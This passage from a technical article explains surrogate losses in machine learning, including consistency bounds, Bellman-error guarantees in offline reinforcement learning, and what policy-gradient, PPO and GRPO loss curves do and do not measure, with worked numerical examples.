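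$$R(f) - R^*_{\mathcal{H}} \;\le\; \sqrt{R_\phi(f) - R^*_{\phi,\mathcal{H}} + M_\phi} \;-\; M$$

where the starred terms are now the lowest values within the class. $M_\phi$ is the price, in squared loss, of having to use one function for all cases instead of choosing the best function in the class separately for each case. $M$ is the same price in error rate.

In the hospital example, choosing scores separately for each group would lower the squared loss from 0.744 to 0.648 and the error rate from 0.38 to 0.22, reductions of 0.096 and 0.16. When training reaches the lowest squared loss in the class, the bound still allows an excess error of $\sqrt{0.096} - 0.16 \approx 0.15$, and the actual excess is 0.08. More training can't remove the 0.15, because it comes from the class. Both reductions are zero if the class can give every case its best score at once.

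Changing the target can also make a surrogate inconsistent. Awasthi and colleagues study classifiers that must stay correct when someone slightly alters the input, and prove that no continuous surrogate is consistent for this task without assumptions about the data.

### Lower loss with worse decisions

Consistency describes what happens as the excess loss approaches zero. It doesn't guarantee that each reduction along the way improves the decisions. Suppose half of all cases are +1 with probability 0.55 and the other half with probability 0.95, so the best scores under squared loss are 0.1 and 0.9. An update to the network's shared weights changes both scores:

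| | Score for the uncertain half | Score for the clear half | Excess squared loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.25 |
| After | −0.05 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.30 |

As in Weaver and Baxter's example with states A and B, the squared error fell, but a correct choice became wrong. The theorem's upper bound on the excess error fell from 0.42 to 0.13, while the actual excess error rose from 0 to 0.05.

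## Do the guarantees survive when each decision affects the next?

The guarantees survive only in weaker forms. Many surrogate losses that yield the best choice in a single decision lead to wrong early choices in a sequence of decisions, even with unlimited data. A small Bellman error still limits the error in a policy's estimated return, but the limit depends on how well the data cover the policy's behavior and is often too loose to be useful.

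### Surrogates for a sequence of treatments

Patients with a chronic disease often receive a series of treatments. A *dynamic treatment regime* is a policy that chooses each treatment based on the patient's history so far, including responses to earlier treatments. In *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Laha, Chapagain and colleagues (2025) study how to use patient records to learn the regime with the highest expected total outcome.

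They start from importance sampling. With two stages, the value of a regime that chooses $d_1$ and then $d_2$ is the average over patients of

$$\frac{Y_1+Y_2}{p_1\,p_2}\;\mathbf{1}[d_1=A_1]\;\mathbf{1}[d_2=A_2]$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the treatments the patient received, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities with which the doctors chose them, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the outcomes. A patient counts only if the regime agrees with both treatments. Each condition jumps between 0 and 1, so training needs a surrogate for their product.

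One option is to add two surrogates, one for each stage, that are both consistent for a single decision. Laha and colleagues prove that the result gives the right second treatment but can give the wrong first one. One of their examples has three first treatments, two second treatments and an outcome only at the end:

| First treatment | Outcome after second treatment 1 | Outcome after second treatment 2 | Best outcome | Sum |
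|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The best regime starts with treatment 1 and reaches an outcome of 5. The additive surrogate leads to treatment 3, the first treatment with the highest sum, and an outcome of only 4. The surrogate's first-stage term includes all patients, whatever second treatment they received, so it compares the first treatments as if a coin flip decided the second.

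Linking the two stages in one loss doesn't necessarily help. In a two-stage version of exponential loss, the preferred first treatment is the one with the highest value of $(\sqrt{q_1}+\sqrt{q_2})^2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two possible outcomes. The values for treatments 1, 2 and 3 are about 10.5, 13.9 and 16, so treatment 3 is again preferred.

For a single decision, consistency requires only that the scores minimizing the loss rank the best treatment first, regardless of the minimum value. In a sequence, the minimum value for the second stage becomes the weight for the first, and it has to rank the first treatments by their best possible outcomes. For exponential loss, this value depends on the outcomes of all second treatments, including those the regime would never choose.

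A two-stage hinge loss gives all three first treatments the same score in this example, even if the outcomes after treatment 1 are 5 and 7, which would make treatment 1 better than the others whatever follows. The loss did give the right first treatment in a third example, where the best regime reached an outcome of 80 and the other first treatments led to at most 3.

Laha and colleagues also prove that, with two stages and under some technical conditions, no surrogate can be consistent if it is smooth and strictly convex, handles all treatments alike, and depends only on the differences between scores. (Their paper calls these surrogates concave because they maximize instead of minimizing.) The family includes two-stage versions of cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural classifiers. An earlier paper, *Finding the Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regime Using Smooth Fisher Consistent Surrogate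 Loss* (2021), has a similar result for two treatments per stage and conjectures that no convex surrogate is consistent.

Laha and colleagues show that a product of non-negative surrogates is consistent if and only if each factor is consistent for a single decision and the factors after the first stage can take a wide enough range of values. For example, each factor could be the probability that a randomized policy gives the patient's actual treatment. Adjusting the second-stage probabilities can then bring the average outcome as close as desired to 5 after treatment 1, but no higher than 4 after treatment 2 or 3, so the first stage compares the right numbers.

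The product isn't convex, so training can get stuck at a poor regime. To reduce this risk, Laha and colleagues restart training from random points and use small batches. Their bound on regret assumes that the remaining optimization error is small.

Another approach is to work backwards, learning the last decision first and then using its estimated value to learn the one before. Each step is then an ordinary single-stage problem, but errors in the later estimates carry over to the earlier ones. Q-learning also relies on estimates of the value of later decisions, so its guarantees depend on how such errors build up.

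### From Bellman error to the error in a return

Suppose a network $Q$ estimates the values of a policy $\pi$ and predicts a return of $J_Q(\pi)$ from the starting states. The training data contain state-action pairs in proportions $D(s,a)$, while the policy visits them in proportions $d^\pi(s,a)$, its discounted occupancy. Jiang and Xie bound the error in the predicted return in four steps.

1. Start from the earlier identity between signed Bellman errors and the error in the return:

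$$J_Q(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\epsilon]$$

2. Replacing each Bellman error with its absolute value can only make the average larger, because errors of opposite sign no longer cancel.
3. The average absolute error is at most the root-mean-square error.
4. Let $C$ be the largest ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/D(s,a)$ over all states and actions. No squared error then counts more than $C$ times as much under the policy as in the data, so $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\epsilon^2]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_D[\epsilon^2]$.

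Together, these steps give

$$|J_Q(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[\epsilon^2]}$$

$C$ is the *concentrability coefficient*. It is 1 if the data have exactly the policy's proportions, and infinite if the policy ever takes an action that the data lack.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100. With a root-mean-square Bellman error of 0.1 and $C = 25$, the bound is $5 \times 0.1 / 0.01 = 50$, so a predicted return of 50 is compatible with every possible true return. To guarantee an error of at most 1, the root-mean-square Bellman error would have to be 0.002, making the mean squared error 2,500 times smaller. Even with perfect coverage, a root-mean-square Bellman error of 0.1 gives a bound of 10.

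An error of 50 can occur. Suppose the policy visits only states that make up 4 percent of the data, in the same proportions as they appear there. If the Bellman error is 0.5 in those states and 0 elsewhere, the root-mean-square error on the data is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.25} = 0.1$, and the predicted return is $0.5/0.01 = 50$ too high. The average error is small because 96 percent of the data comes from states that the policy never visits, where the error is 0.

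A developer usually can't calculate $C$, one of the two numbers in the bound, because it depends on which states the policy would visit. The other number is the true Bellman error, which the squared TD loss overestimates when transitions are random.

Still, this bound avoids importance sampling's exponential growth with episode length. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment with one state and two actions, where coin flips chose the actions in the data. For a policy that always takes the same action, $C$ is 2 however long the episode is.

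The structure of the model can also make up for missing data. Suppose each state has a single feature $x$, and the Bellman error is always proportional to $x$. If all the data come from states with $x = 2$ and the policy visits only states with $x = 1$, then $C$ is infinite. But the Bellman error in the states the policy visits is half the error in the states in the data, so the error in the return is still bounded. Jiang and Xie give tighter coverage measures that use this kind of structure.

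### Covering a policy that training has yet to find

Finding a good policy takes more coverage than evaluating a given one. Write $TQ$ for the targets with a maximum over next actions, $\pi_Q$ for the greedy policy and $\pi^*$ for the best policy. Jiang and Xie show that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_Q)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[TQ-Q]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_Q}}[Q-TQ]\Big)$$

The first term is large if the estimates are below their targets where the best policy goes, and the second is large if they are above their targets where the greedy policy goes. With the same numbers as before, and $C = 25$ for both policies, each term contributes up to 50, so the bound on regret is 100, which is the whole range of possible returns.

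The standard guarantee requires data that cover every greedy policy training might produce, because nobody knows in advance which one it will be. Such data may be impossible to collect. If an agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps and every sequence of actions leads to a different final state, there are about a million final states, and a dataset of ordinary size will miss most of them.

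*Pessimistic* algorithms avoid this requirement by choosing the policy with the highest lower limit on its return instead of the one with the highest estimate. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.6 over many trials, with a margin of error of 0.05, and another has an average of 0.9 over two trials, with a margin of 0.6. The lower limits are 0.55 and 0.3, so a pessimistic algorithm picks the first action.

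For longer sequences, one version keeps every value function whose estimated Bellman error is below a threshold, rates each policy by the lowest return any of them predicts, and picks the policy with the highest rating. Its guarantee compares that policy with the policies the data cover, so the data no longer have to cover all the others. But it no longer chooses a policy using only the value function with the lowest loss.

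### Why a larger network can make fitting less reliable

Good coverage doesn't ensure that training will produce accurate values. In the earlier example, two states have estimates $w$ and $2w$, the first state leads to the second, and the second leads to itself. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) diverges in this example even with infinite data and a model that can represent the true values. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal amounts of data from both states, $w$ grows by 8 percent per round.

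Coverage isn't the problem here. When the policy starts in the first state, its discounted occupancy is 0.1 for that state and 0.9 for the second. Each state makes up half the data, so $C$ is only 1.8. If the data matched the policy's proportions, $w$ would shrink by about 8 percent per round.

The missing condition is *Bellman completeness*, which requires that for every value function the model can represent, it can also represent the average targets computed from that function. FQE needs this because each iteration must fit targets computed from the previous iteration's value function.

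In supervised learning, a larger class of models can always fit the best prediction at least as well. By contrast, Jiang and Xie point out that enlarging a class can make Bellman completeness fail. The two-state example shows how, with $w = 1$ at the start wherever the weight can change:

| Model | Can it represent all its targets? | Estimates after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ fixed at 0 | Yes | 0, 0 |
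| One adjustable weight | No | about 10, 20 |
| A separate weight for each state | Yes | about 0.08, 0.08 |

All three models can represent the true values of 0. Making $w$ adjustable adds new value functions, but the model can't represent their targets, which are $1.8w$ in both states. With a separate weight for each state, it can. Practical networks are far too small to have a separate weight for every state, so a developer who adds layers can't tell whether the new network is closer to completeness or further from it.

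This failure would at least be visible in a log, because the squared loss remaining after each round's best fit grows by about 17 percent from one round to the next, along with the estimates.

Completeness does hold in some structured environments. For example, if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features, the targets are linear in those features too, whatever value function is used to compute them. When completeness and coverage both hold, FQE has a guarantee similar to the one above, although the data must cover the states the policy visits at each time step separately.

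Minimizing the Bellman error directly would give the right answer, $w = 0$, in the two-state example. But when transitions are random, the variance correction that Antos and colleagues proposed also needs Bellman completeness if its second function comes from the same class as the value estimates.

Jiang and Xie conclude that reinforcement learning lacks the single, consistent loss that supervised learning has. FQE minimizes a different loss in every round, the squared TD loss can have its minimum at the wrong values, and the Bellman error can't be determined from recorded transitions alone.

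### Minimizing the residual or maximizing the return

Geist and colleagues remove most of these difficulties to test whether the Bellman residual would be a good objective under ideal conditions. They search over policies instead of value functions and use each policy's true values. Their residual is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\left[\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\right]$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of states used for training. It measures how much the agent would gain on average by taking the best action once and then going back to its policy. The gain is never negative, so there is no need to square it, and the variance problem disappears.

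The regret equals the average advantage of the best policy's actions over the states that the best policy visits, divided by $1-\gamma$. Each of these advantages is at most the gain in the formula above. Changing the distribution of states, as in the earlier derivation, then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)\right]\;\le\;\frac{C^*}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\right]$$

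where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states that people care about, and $C^*$ measures how well $\nu$ covers the states that the best policy visits.

The three-room corridor shows why $C^*$ matters. An agent that always goes left earns nothing from any room. In room 1, a single step to the right wouldn't help, because the agent would then turn back. The residual there is 0, as it is for the best policy. Changing one action helps only in room 3, where it adds 1 to the return. If $\nu$ contains only the starting room, the worst and best policies both get a perfect score.

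Geist and colleagues tested how often this matters on 100 randomly generated decision processes. Each had 30 states, 4 actions, two possible next states for every action, and a discount factor of 0.99. A tenth of the states gave random rewards between 1 and 2. One algorithm minimized the residual, and the other directly maximized the average return from states drawn from $\nu$. Both used the same kind of policy and ran for 1,000 steps with exact gradients, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

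The comparison depended on the training states:

- With $\nu$ and $\mu$ both uniform over all states, minimizing the residual did reduce regret, but much less effectively than maximizing the return. The second algorithm often reduced regret while the residual rose.
- With $\nu$ equal to the best policy's own occupancy, the two algorithms did about equally well. This choice is unrealistic, because it requires knowing the best policy already.
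- In the last experiment, all episodes started in one state, and $\nu$ mixed that state with the best policy's occupancy so that $C^*$ ranged from 1 to 25. Direct maximization did equally well throughout. Residual minimization got much worse as $C^*$ increased, until it barely improved on the initial policy.

In the last experiment, residual minimization consistently reached the lower residual, so choosing an algorithm by its residual would have meant choosing the worse one. The theory wouldn't have identified the better algorithm either. The known bound for direct maximization contains the same $C^*$ and has a worse dependence on the discount factor, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but direct maximization's results didn't depend on $C^*$.

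The experiments used small, artificial problems, but the result is more telling because the conditions were ideal. Residual minimization failed when trained on the wrong states, even with the true values and exact gradients, which a real training run lacks.

### Newer losses for finding a policy

*Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, from 2026, studies a different residual, the squared difference between the estimates and targets that use the maximum over next actions. The maximum makes this loss nonconvex and gives it kinks wherever the greedy policy changes. But if the model has a separate estimate for every state and action, a suitable form of gradient descent on this single loss provably reaches the best policy's values, which minimize the loss and are the only point where training can settle.

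With a linear model, the guarantee is weaker. Any point the method approaches is stationary, meaning that the gradient method can make no further progress there, but there may be several such points. According to the paper, it is generally difficult to relate the policy at each one to the best policy. The method still has an advantage over repeated fitting, which may not settle at all. Replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation allows ordinary gradient descent, though the solution then satisfies a slightly different Bellman equation.

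The paper also bounds the greedy policy's loss of value at any state and action by

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s,a}\epsilon(s,a)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the Bellman error with the maximum. There is no coverage coefficient because the sum includes every state and action, but this makes the bound grow with the size of the problem. With 30 states, 4 actions, a Bellman error of 0.1 everywhere and a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 217. The largest single Bellman error would give a bound of 19.8. The analysis also assumes known transition probabilities, so it doesn't solve the problem of estimating the residual from recorded data.

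*Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bellman equation with an inequality, choosing the highest value estimates that never exceed their own targets. The Bellman error is then never positive. The value error is a discounted sum of Bellman errors, so the estimates never exceed the policy's true values, whatever the form of the model. The proof requires a known environment, but the practical version uses sampled targets.

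Eshwar and colleagues compared this method with standard deep Q-learning on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, over ten runs for each network size. With two layers of 8 units, the average discounted return late in training was 85 for their method and 42 for deep Q-learning, out of a possible 99.3. With layers of 256 units, the returns were 99 and 75. The deep Q-learning critic often predicted returns above the maximum, even as the policy got worse, while the new critic's estimates stayed below the actual returns.

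Overestimation didn't always come with bad behavior, though. On a second balancing task, an actor-critic method called DDPG also overestimated its returns but finished with average scores between 98 and 100 at every network size.

### Comparing runs with different discount factors

Dividing the Bellman error by the size of the values, to account for the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, can give misleading comparisons between runs with different discount factors. In *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction*, Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict which states an agent will visit, so that the same network can estimate values for many different goals. As they raised the discount factor toward 1 in a simulated four-room maze, this relative error fell sharply, but the absolute Bellman error rose and the agent's return got worse.

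Part of the fall in relative error follows from the arithmetic. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and every value estimate is 1 percent too high.

| Discount factor | True value | Overestimate | Bellman error | Bellman error relative to true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001% |

The relative Bellman error is 50 times smaller in the second row, even though the estimates are no more accurate in percentage terms.

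Azad and colleagues suggest that the absolute error is a better warning sign because it determines the size of the gradients. They hypothesize that larger errors make the updates noisier and training less stable. The absolute error also has a limit, since it is the same in both rows of the table even though the second overestimate is 50 times larger.

Increasing the learned representation from 25 to 400 dimensions also failed to improve returns, and it raised the absolute Bellman error. Making the agent repeat each chosen action for several steps, typically 5 to 10 in the mazes, did improve returns, without raising the absolute Bellman error. Returns began to fall again when each action was repeated 50 times, because the agent's control became too coarse.

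## What does the loss of a policy-gradient method measure?

Policy-gradient methods optimize return directly instead of solving the Bellman equation, but the number logged as the loss doesn't measure return. Only its gradient is informative, and only for the current policy on data that policy has just produced.

### Deriving the loss

Write $R(\tau)$ for the return of an episode $\tau$, and $P_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ produces that episode. The expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$. Its gradient follows in three steps:

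1. The return of a given episode doesn't depend on the weights, so $\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau)$.
2. Since $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, this sum is an average over the policy's own episodes, $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)]$.
3. $P_\theta(\tau)$ is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$.

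An action can't affect earlier rewards, and subtracting the state's value doesn't change the average. Replacing the return with the advantage therefore gives the same gradient with less noise:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Training software differentiates functions automatically, so programmers need a function whose gradient is the policy-gradient estimate. The gradient of the policy loss, $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \hat A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, equals that estimate except for the sign and a constant factor.

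Suppose an agent makes one decision. Action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0, and the policy picks A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The advantages are $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B, so the average loss on fresh data is $-p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Expected return $p$ | Average loss | Downhill slope of the loss | Uphill slope of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
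| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | −0.198 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | −0.045 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The slopes match in every row, with the data and advantages held fixed. But the loss falls and then rises while the policy keeps improving.

The match also ends after the first update. Suppose A now earns 1 with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the policy picks each half the time. In one batch of two, A fails and B succeeds. With a baseline of 0.5, their estimated advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. Repeated updates on this batch can push the loss toward minus infinity by making A ever less likely, while the expected return falls from 0.5 toward 0.4. OpenAI warns that performance usually collapses when the loss on a batch is pushed toward minus infinity.

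It can still make sense to call this number a loss, because it trains a network, and a classifier's cross-entropy loss doesn't equal its accuracy either. With large batches and small enough steps, each step down the policy loss should also raise the expected return, though by an unpredictable amount. For example, if a robot earns a reward only when every movement is accurate to 1 millimeter, reducing its errors from 10 millimeters to 5 can lower a loss based on a critic's estimates without earning any reward. The comparison with cross-entropy is also limited, because a lower cross-entropy on a fixed set of held-out examples means better predicted probabilities, and the policy loss has no such fixed test.

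### A loss of zero at every success rate

GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, makes the problem especially clear. For an answer with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

The loss is $-\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \rho_i \hat A_i$, where $G$ is the number of answers and $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Before the first update on a batch, every $\rho_i$ is 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage. Suppose a model writes four answers and each correct one earns 1:

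| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Loss at first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | none | 0 |

The loss is zero in every row, although the success rate ranges from 25 to 100 percent. In the first two rows, the gradient still makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. In the last row, all four answers are correct, so the standard deviation is zero. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) explains that groups with identical rewards get zero advantage, which makes the gradient zero too. The same would happen if all four answers were wrong.

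This calculation gives each answer equal weight and leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Changing either assumption produces a nonzero loss that still doesn't measure success. If the software weights answers by length, one correct answer of 100 tokens and three wrong ones of 200 tokens each give a loss of about +0.25. With the same weighting, one correct answer of 600 tokens and three wrong ones of 100 tokens each give a loss of about −0.96.

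When the loss includes a divergence penalty and the weights are equal, the loss at the first update equals the penalty. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the divergence by 0.005, so a divergence of 0.2 would add 0.001 to the loss. The divergence is zero at the start of training, so the loss can rise from zero while the model learns.

### Why old data stop being useful

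Collecting new episodes is expensive, so most methods make several updates on each batch. They rely on a surrogate objective that goes back to Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002. The exact gain from replacing an old policy with a new one is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\big]$$

where $d^\pi$ describes the states that the new policy visits. Nobody has data from those states yet, so the surrogate uses the old policy's states and corrects only the action probabilities:

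$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_{\text{old}}},\, a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\right]$$

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the surrogate and the true gain have the same value and gradient at the old policy. Farther from the old policy, the surrogate can indicate an improvement when the policy has gotten worse, or the reverse.

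Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road, which earns 0.5, or a shortcut over a bridge, which earns 1 if it crosses carefully and 0 otherwise. The old policy takes the shortcut 10 percent of the time and crosses carefully 90 percent of the time, for an expected return of 0.54. An update to the shared weights makes the shortcut more likely but careful crossing less likely:

| Shortcut | Careful crossing | Gain according to the surrogate | True gain |
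|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 85% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 55% | 65% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.31 | −0.14 |

The surrogate underestimates the harm from careless crossings because the old policy reached the bridge in only a tenth of its episodes.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore maximizes the surrogate under a limit on the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO replaces the limit with a simpler clipped objective. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the new to the old probability of an action, it maximizes the average of

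$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the robot gets no further credit for choosing the shortcut once the shortcut's probability passes 12 percent. Taking the minimum leaves the penalty for careless crossings unclipped, so it keeps growing as those crossings become more likely.

Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability further, but updates for other actions can still change it through the shared weights. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) cites growing evidence that PPO may leave the trust region it is supposed to stay within.

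Language models make the approximation harder because a single answer contains thousands of actions. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact correction for an answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, while the usual token-level objective in effect approximates this product as 1 plus the sum of the ratios' deviations from 1. For a 1,000-token answer in which every ratio is 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. If every ratio is 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation is 2. At 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11.

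The ratios can differ from 1 even without an update, because the software that generates answers often calculates slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect on a 30-billion-parameter model that activates only some of its components for each token. Training was most stable with one update per batch and a correction for the software mismatch. With several updates per batch, stable training required both clipping and a method that kept the choice of active components fixed.

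*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the classical bound on the surrogate's error for a 4,096-token answer. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at any token, the bound is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. If the divergence over the whole answer is 0.01, the paper's own bounds reduce this to 8.2, which is still too high to guarantee improvement. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual error may be small.

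### Measuring the gradient and the surrogate

The policy loss is useful only if a batch gives a good estimate of the gradient. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested this for PPO and TRPO on the simulated robots Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. Standard implementations used about 2,000 state-action pairs per update. For Humanoid, the study approximated the true gradient with ten million pairs and measured the cosine similarity between this approximation and estimates from fewer pairs. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

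At the usual sample size, the gradient estimates were poorly aligned with the true gradient, and their cosine similarity with it was sometimes zero or negative. Alignment was worse on Humanoid, the hardest task, and declined as training progressed, but the agents still improved. Small steps in a slightly uphill direction can add up to progress, though Ilyas and colleagues said it was still unclear why the agents succeeded.

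Researchers moved the policy's weights along the update direction and measured both the true reward and the surrogate objective that training optimizes, using a million state-action pairs for each measurement of reward. Early in training, the two roughly agreed. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. Using far more data for each update largely fixed this mismatch for TRPO, but PPO's steps still lowered the reward, so sampling noise wasn't the only problem.

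Even an accurate gradient gives little information about how large a step to take. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, plotted return along gradients estimated from a million steps and found "cliffs", where return holds steady or rises briefly and then drops sharply. They then trained agents briefly from 12 checkpoints near cliffs and 12 others, using eight combinations of settings. A2C, an actor-critic method without clipping, lost between 0.3 and 8.5 percent of its reward near cliffs and usually gained elsewhere. PPO's reward changed by at most 0.4 percent in either group. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids cliffs, but PPO also barely improved at the other checkpoints, so its stability near cliffs may partly reflect smaller steps.

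In 2026, Wei and colleagues repeated the gradient measurements on two simulated control tasks, with about two million episodes for the reference gradient. They found that a simple formula predicts the expected cosine for a batch of $B$ episodes:

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach, and $\nu$ measures the noise. On HalfCheetah, GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 for 5-step episodes to 4,032 for 200-step episodes. With $c = 1$ and 1,024 episodes, the formula gives a cosine of 0.94 for the short episodes and 0.45 for the long ones.

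PPO's critic usually reduced the noise on HalfCheetah, but its errors also lowered $c$, and more data can't fix that. These effects would favor PPO with small batches and GRPO with large ones. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a language model on mathematics. The best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 answers per batch, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or 4,096. But the researchers did not measure the language model's gradients.

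*GradAlign* (2026) gives more direct evidence of noise in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It scores training problems by how well their gradients align with those of validation problems. The correlation between the original scores and scores recalculated from new answers was only 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. These correlations measure how repeatable the scores are, but the scores could still be biased. Neither of these 2026 studies compares the surrogate with true reward around a language model's weights, as Ilyas and colleagues did for robots.

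### What the other curves diagnose

Training logs contain several numbers that are more useful than the policy loss for finding specific problems:

| Logged quantity | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old policy | How far the updates have moved from the policy that produced the data |
| Clip fraction | The share of actions whose probability ratio has left the clipping range |
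| Largest probability ratio | Stale data, or a mismatch between generation and training software |
| Gradient norm | Sudden large updates, or a lack of training signal |
| Share of groups with identical rewards | Prompts that currently teach the model nothing |
| Entropy | How evenly the policy spreads probability over its options |

None of these shows whether the policy is good. Identical rewards can mean that the model has mastered a prompt or that it always fails, and the clip fraction can be low while the policy takes small steps in the wrong direction.

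Averages can also hide rare but large changes. In an example based on one by Li and colleagues, the new and old policies have a divergence of 1 in a context that comes up once in 10,000 answers and agree everywhere else, so the average divergence per answer is only 0.0001. PPO's clipping doesn't control the largest divergence either, although all of Li and colleagues' error bounds depend on it.

Reusing data more often can raise the training reward without a matching gain on tests. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one, two or four updates per batch. More updates increased the training reward, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests rose by less than 1 percentage point, and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell.

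### Does falling entropy predict reward?

The entropy of a choice is $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$. It is 0.69 for a coin flip, 0.06 for a choice with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, and 0 when one option has probability 1. People training language models usually log the average entropy over tokens.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless researchers intervened, while performance leveled off. They fitted the relationship between test performance $R$ and entropy with

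$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

For example, if $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.7$, performance is 0.43 when entropy is 1, 0.54 when it is 0.5, and 0.60 when it is 0. On this account, the model gains performance by losing entropy, so its performance at zero entropy is a ceiling that researchers can predict before training ends.

According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page for software that implements the method, entropy falls when training reinforces actions that are already likely and rises when it reinforces good but rare ones. Cui and colleagues limited the updates that reduce entropy most. One version, KL-Cov, raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

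Later experiments show that performance can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training. After an initial drop, entropy fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to +0.63 for following instructions, and was 0.09 for the mathematics benchmark MATH500. In GRPO, which can clip probability ratios as PPO does, raising the upper clipping threshold from 0.2 to 0.28 was enough to make entropy increase during training.

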